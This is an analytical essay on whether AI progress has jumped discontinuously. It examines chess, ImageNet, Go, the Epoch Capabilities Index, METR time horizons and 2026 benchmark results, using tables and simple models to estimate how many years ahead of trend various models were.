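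An earlier Princeton blog post had used the straight-line rise in chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing power can produce slower growth in ability. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) responds to readers who objected that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. They had a point, because every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. But a jump equals the same number of years of progress on a straight line in Elo as on an exponential curve in odds.

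Other readers pointed out that the graph omitted AlphaZero. In 2017 its developer, DeepMind, reported that it had won 28 games and drawn 72 against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. If the best programs were gaining 30 to 50 points a year, AlphaZero was two or three years ahead. Some of that lead may have come from Google's specialised chips.

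The evidence on image recognition is much thinner. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition by mislabelling only 16.4% of the photographs. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates the previous trend from the only two earlier competitions, whose winners mislabelled 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. The last column below repeats the calculation as if the 2011 winner had mislabelled 27%.

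| Measure of progress | AlexNet's jump (years) | Jump if the 2011 error had been 27% (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 | 8 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 | 10 |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 6 | 14 |

A difference of 1.2 percentage points in one team's result could have moved AlexNet past the ten-year mark. AlexNet was clearly a big advance on the previous year, but two data points are too few to show how surprising it was.

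Similar methods had uneven effects in other areas. *Performance Trends in AI*, published in January 2017, calls deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) a discontinuous advance in speech recognition, but finds that it generally did no better than the existing trend in language processing. Google researchers published the transformer a few months later.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, which corresponds to a lead of over 1,000 Elo points. DeepMind said that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. But experts can be wrong by ten years even when a trend is smooth, so the mistaken forecast doesn't show that progress was discontinuous.

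AlphaGo's lead also depended on its hardware, as the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* explains. DeepMind estimated a rating of about 2,180 for a version with one graphics processor and about 3,170 for one with 280. Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, was rated about 1,930, so AlphaGo led it by roughly 250 points with one graphics processor and 1,240 with 280. Other groups had also begun to use deep learning for Go, and the Future of Life Institute concludes that their progress slightly reduces AlphaGo's lead over the trend but doesn't remove it.

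Go was the kind of neglected area where Christiano expects jumps, since most Go programs had come from small teams. Yudkowsky gave more weight to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without any human games. After three days of playing itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. He saw this as evidence that a simple, general method could pass through the human range very quickly. But AlphaGo Zero used far more computation in training than was usual at the time, so a forecaster who knew DeepMind's budget would have had less reason to be surprised. Progress in Go probably did jump, but it is hard to estimate how many years of progress the jump represented without a long record of programs on equal hardware.

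### One score from many tests

A single game or test is a narrow basis for judging language models, which people use for many kinds of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one score. It assumes that each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, using models tested on more than one benchmark to compare the benchmarks. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch explains that only the differences between scores are meaningful.

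The table shows two imaginary benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150. Their steepness is 0.2 and 0.6.

| Ability | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle benchmark | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Steep benchmark | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

Ability rises by the same five points in each column, but the score on the steep benchmark goes from 5% to 95% in two steps, so someone who watched only that benchmark would report a breakthrough.

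Combining benchmarks into one index smooths out jumps that happen at different times. If a new model is much better at programming but at nothing else, the index will rise only a little. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. But if a model suddenly improves at everything, the index will jump too. The index is therefore a fairly good test for the sudden gain in generality that Yudkowsky expects, but a poor one for a sudden gain in a single dangerous skill.

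Epoch's scores have other weaknesses. Developers can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and they choose which results to publish, though Epoch runs many tests itself. Scores for old models also change as new results come in. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 in one of Epoch's tables and 155.6 in another.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the single score into several abilities and compares AI with people on each. It estimates that around summer 2026, AI matched skilled generalists at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. Human experts were still ahead in *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Four of the paper's ten runs reached a different solution that moves these dates by months or years, so the split into abilities is less certain than the overall trend.

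### Half a year ahead, or nearly two

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI scores it at 135.8. The best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released twelve weeks before, scored 130. If the index had been rising by 8 points a year, the 5.8-point gain equals about 0.72 years of progress. Subtracting the 0.23 years that had passed leaves a jump of about half a year of progress beyond the earlier rate.

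The result depends heavily on the past rate:

| Past rate | Points a year | o1-preview's jump |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for after April 2024 | 15 | 2 months |
| Epoch's estimate for before April 2024 | 8 | 6 months |
| Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models | 6 | 9 months |
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 20 months |

The last rate is misleadingly low because it starts with GPT-4, which was far ahead of other models when OpenAI released it in March 2023. No model on Epoch AI's list beat it for almost a year, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. GPT-4 may have been the larger of the two jumps. It scored 126.2, while a June 2023 version of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 scored 113. At 8 points a year, that 13.2-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. But Epoch has much less reliable data from before 2023, so nobody can measure GPT-4's jump well.

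The scores are also very uncertain. The 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3. At the past rate of 8 points a year, the jump could equal anything from almost no progress to eleven months of it. o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, scored slightly higher than o1-preview.

### A faster trend

The lasting increase in speed mattered more than any of these jumps. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the index rises by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A newer Epoch AI analysis finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

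The fitted line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on the day o1-preview came out, when the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate, so reasoning models seem to have brought a small jump as well as faster progress. The jump is not robust, because Epoch's 90% range for the next non-reasoning record extended to 137.7, high enough to include both of OpenAI's new models.

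If the older line had continued, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which put it about three years ahead of that line. Models released since 2024 built up this lead in small steps. The table shows some of the largest steps, measured against the newer rate of 14 points a year.

| Model | Points gained | Days since the last record | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
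| o1 (December 2024) | 6.0 | 96 | 2.0 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.4 | 16 | 1.6 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 3.2 | 49 | 1.1 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 4.5 | 86 | 1.0 month |

Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. The trend it had fitted to models up to Fable 5 predicted 165.3 for that date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. The most impressive model of the year was therefore about six weeks ahead of the trend.

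Years are an awkward unit for measuring jumps in such a fast trend. A ten-year jump would require a gain of more than 140 points at once, over twice the gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023 that scored 96, and Fable 5. It is hard to imagine any AI model making such a jump, and much smaller ones could matter. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a jump of only six months, or 7 points, would multiply the time horizon by about 2.6.

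### Time horizons

METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to each system's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates give these values:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
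|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

METR's data also show progress speeding up. *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole record since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's data to October 2024, six months later than the one in its own index.

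Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in ten weeks. If the trend is a doubling every 89 days, Opus 4.6 was about one month ahead of it. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. If the correction lowers the value for Opus 4.5 by the full 20%, Opus 4.6 was two months ahead.

The 80% horizon is much shorter. By the formula, it equals h ÷ 4^(1/b). In METR's original study of 2025, it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a b of 0.86. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, and would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. (METR has too few results at that level of reliability to test the last figure.)

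The 50% and 80% horizons don't always rise together. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, far above the 2 hours 42 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, slightly below the other model's 32. So Opus 4.5 set a clear record for uses where failing half the time is acceptable, but not for those that require success four times out of five. The 95% interval for its 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty, so a jump equal to several months of progress could go undetected.

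### When narrow scores leap

In 2026, scores on single benchmarks moved much more abruptly than the index. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The same models score 150.0, 158.7 and 162.5 on the index.

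A gradual rise in ability may explain most of this. If Opus 4.5 scored exactly 10%, an S-shaped curve through its result and Fable 5's puts GPT-5.5 at about 67%, fairly close to its real score. The agreement is partly circular, because mathematics scores help determine the index. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates why such a test is informative only for a while. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier locates an AI's ability to within about 0.75 points on the index, but a score of 95% locates it only to within 4 points.

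ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. It puts an AI system into simple game-like worlds without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the group that runs it, reported the following on its standard setup:

| Model | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March 2026) | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 161.6 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 62.7% |

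Part of the steepness comes from the scoring, as with other tests that give little credit for partial success. ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needs by the number a system makes, then squares the result. A system that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

Scores also depend on how the test is run. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard test removes that reasoning after each move so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. Someone who compared Opus 5's 30% with Astra's 99.9% would mistake a change in the test for a gain in ability, much as the faster computer made the 2008 progress in chess software look larger than it was.

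The same new model can also make a small gain on one test and a huge one on another. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Business Standard reports a rise from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for Astra. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives these results:

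| | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

If Sol had the same chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would have solved 96% of the tasks within four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so it must have had almost no chance on many of them. Astra solved nearly all of those tasks at least once. So Astra gained new abilities and also became more reliable at what Sol could already do, at least by OpenAI's own measurements.

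### Was Claude Mythos Preview off trend?

The sharpest dispute of 2026 about a single model was over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic reported that its models' progress had sped up, by an amount that depended on when it assumed the speedup began. It measured this progress with its own version of Epoch's index. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*, that version draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect Epoch's data with Anthropic's, so one can't place Anthropic's scores on Epoch's trend.

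METR's result doesn't show whether the model was on trend or far ahead of it. If the time horizon was doubling every four months, a model that came two months after Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 17 hours. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with either possibility. METR had too few long tasks to tell the difference, and says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

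The best evidence for a jump comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

Going from never finishing to finishing three times in ten sounds like a threshold, and for an attacker it may be one. But suppose that all the steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure:

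| Chance of failing each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 16 | 21% |
| 2.4% | 22 | 46% |

Halving the failure rate is enough to raise the average from 16 to 22. Both models finished less often than this simple calculation implies, probably because the later steps are harder. The network also had no defenders, so even a complete attack doesn't show that the model could take over a well-protected company.

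Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the attack. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had found something its rivals lacked, though it doesn't rule out that the whole industry had sped up. The institute did find that progress on its other cyber tasks was ahead of its earlier trend. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, was only half a point above the trend line on Epoch's index, or about two weeks early. Most likely, Mythos Preview was unusually strong in computer security but close to the trend in general ability.

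### Results from late 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-6 Astra, continued the pattern of modest steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work on which the older model had scored 59.3%. It also gained 9 points on a test of scientific work. It made both gains at less than a third of the cost. For a company that pays by the task, the lower cost may matter more than the higher scores.

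Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models did real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which led Epoch's index. This suggests that the index shouldn't be treated as a measure of usefulness at work. Epoch also changed the index's statistical method that month, so scores from before and after the change are comparable only if both come from the same edition of the index.

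### A few large ideas behind a smooth curve

Smooth scores don't show that the ideas behind them were small. A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implied that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to the same result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible by removing important ones from small models and measuring how much less efficient training became. The ideas they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and the literature suggested another factor of less than 10 from ideas they had not tested. Together, these multiply to less than 100.

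They then compared transformers with the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used. They could account for a factor of 6,930 by extending this pattern to the largest models, with most of it coming from the switch to transformers.

An invention like this can improve results smoothly for years. Suppose a new design has no advantage in a small model, but its advantage doubles whenever developers use ten times as much computation:

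| Computation | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the new design | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If developers use ten times as much computation every two years, efficiency improves by about 41% a year for eight years. Someone looking at the curve might attribute the improvement to a steady stream of small discoveries, even though it came from a single discovery at the start.

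In the same example, progress could jump if researchers found the design only in year eight, when they already had 10,000 units of computation. They could then gain the whole factor of 16 at once, much as aeroplanes became much faster than ships before they could cross the Atlantic. Researchers would probably test the design on small models first, where it shows little benefit, so they might overlook it. But if they tested it at several sizes, they would see the advantage growing and have some warning.

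The evidence for this account is incomplete. Nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computation as the largest transformers, so the size of the gap at that scale is an extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which are the best recent candidate for another large idea. Their arrival put Epoch's index only a few months ahead of its trend, and progress was then faster for two years.
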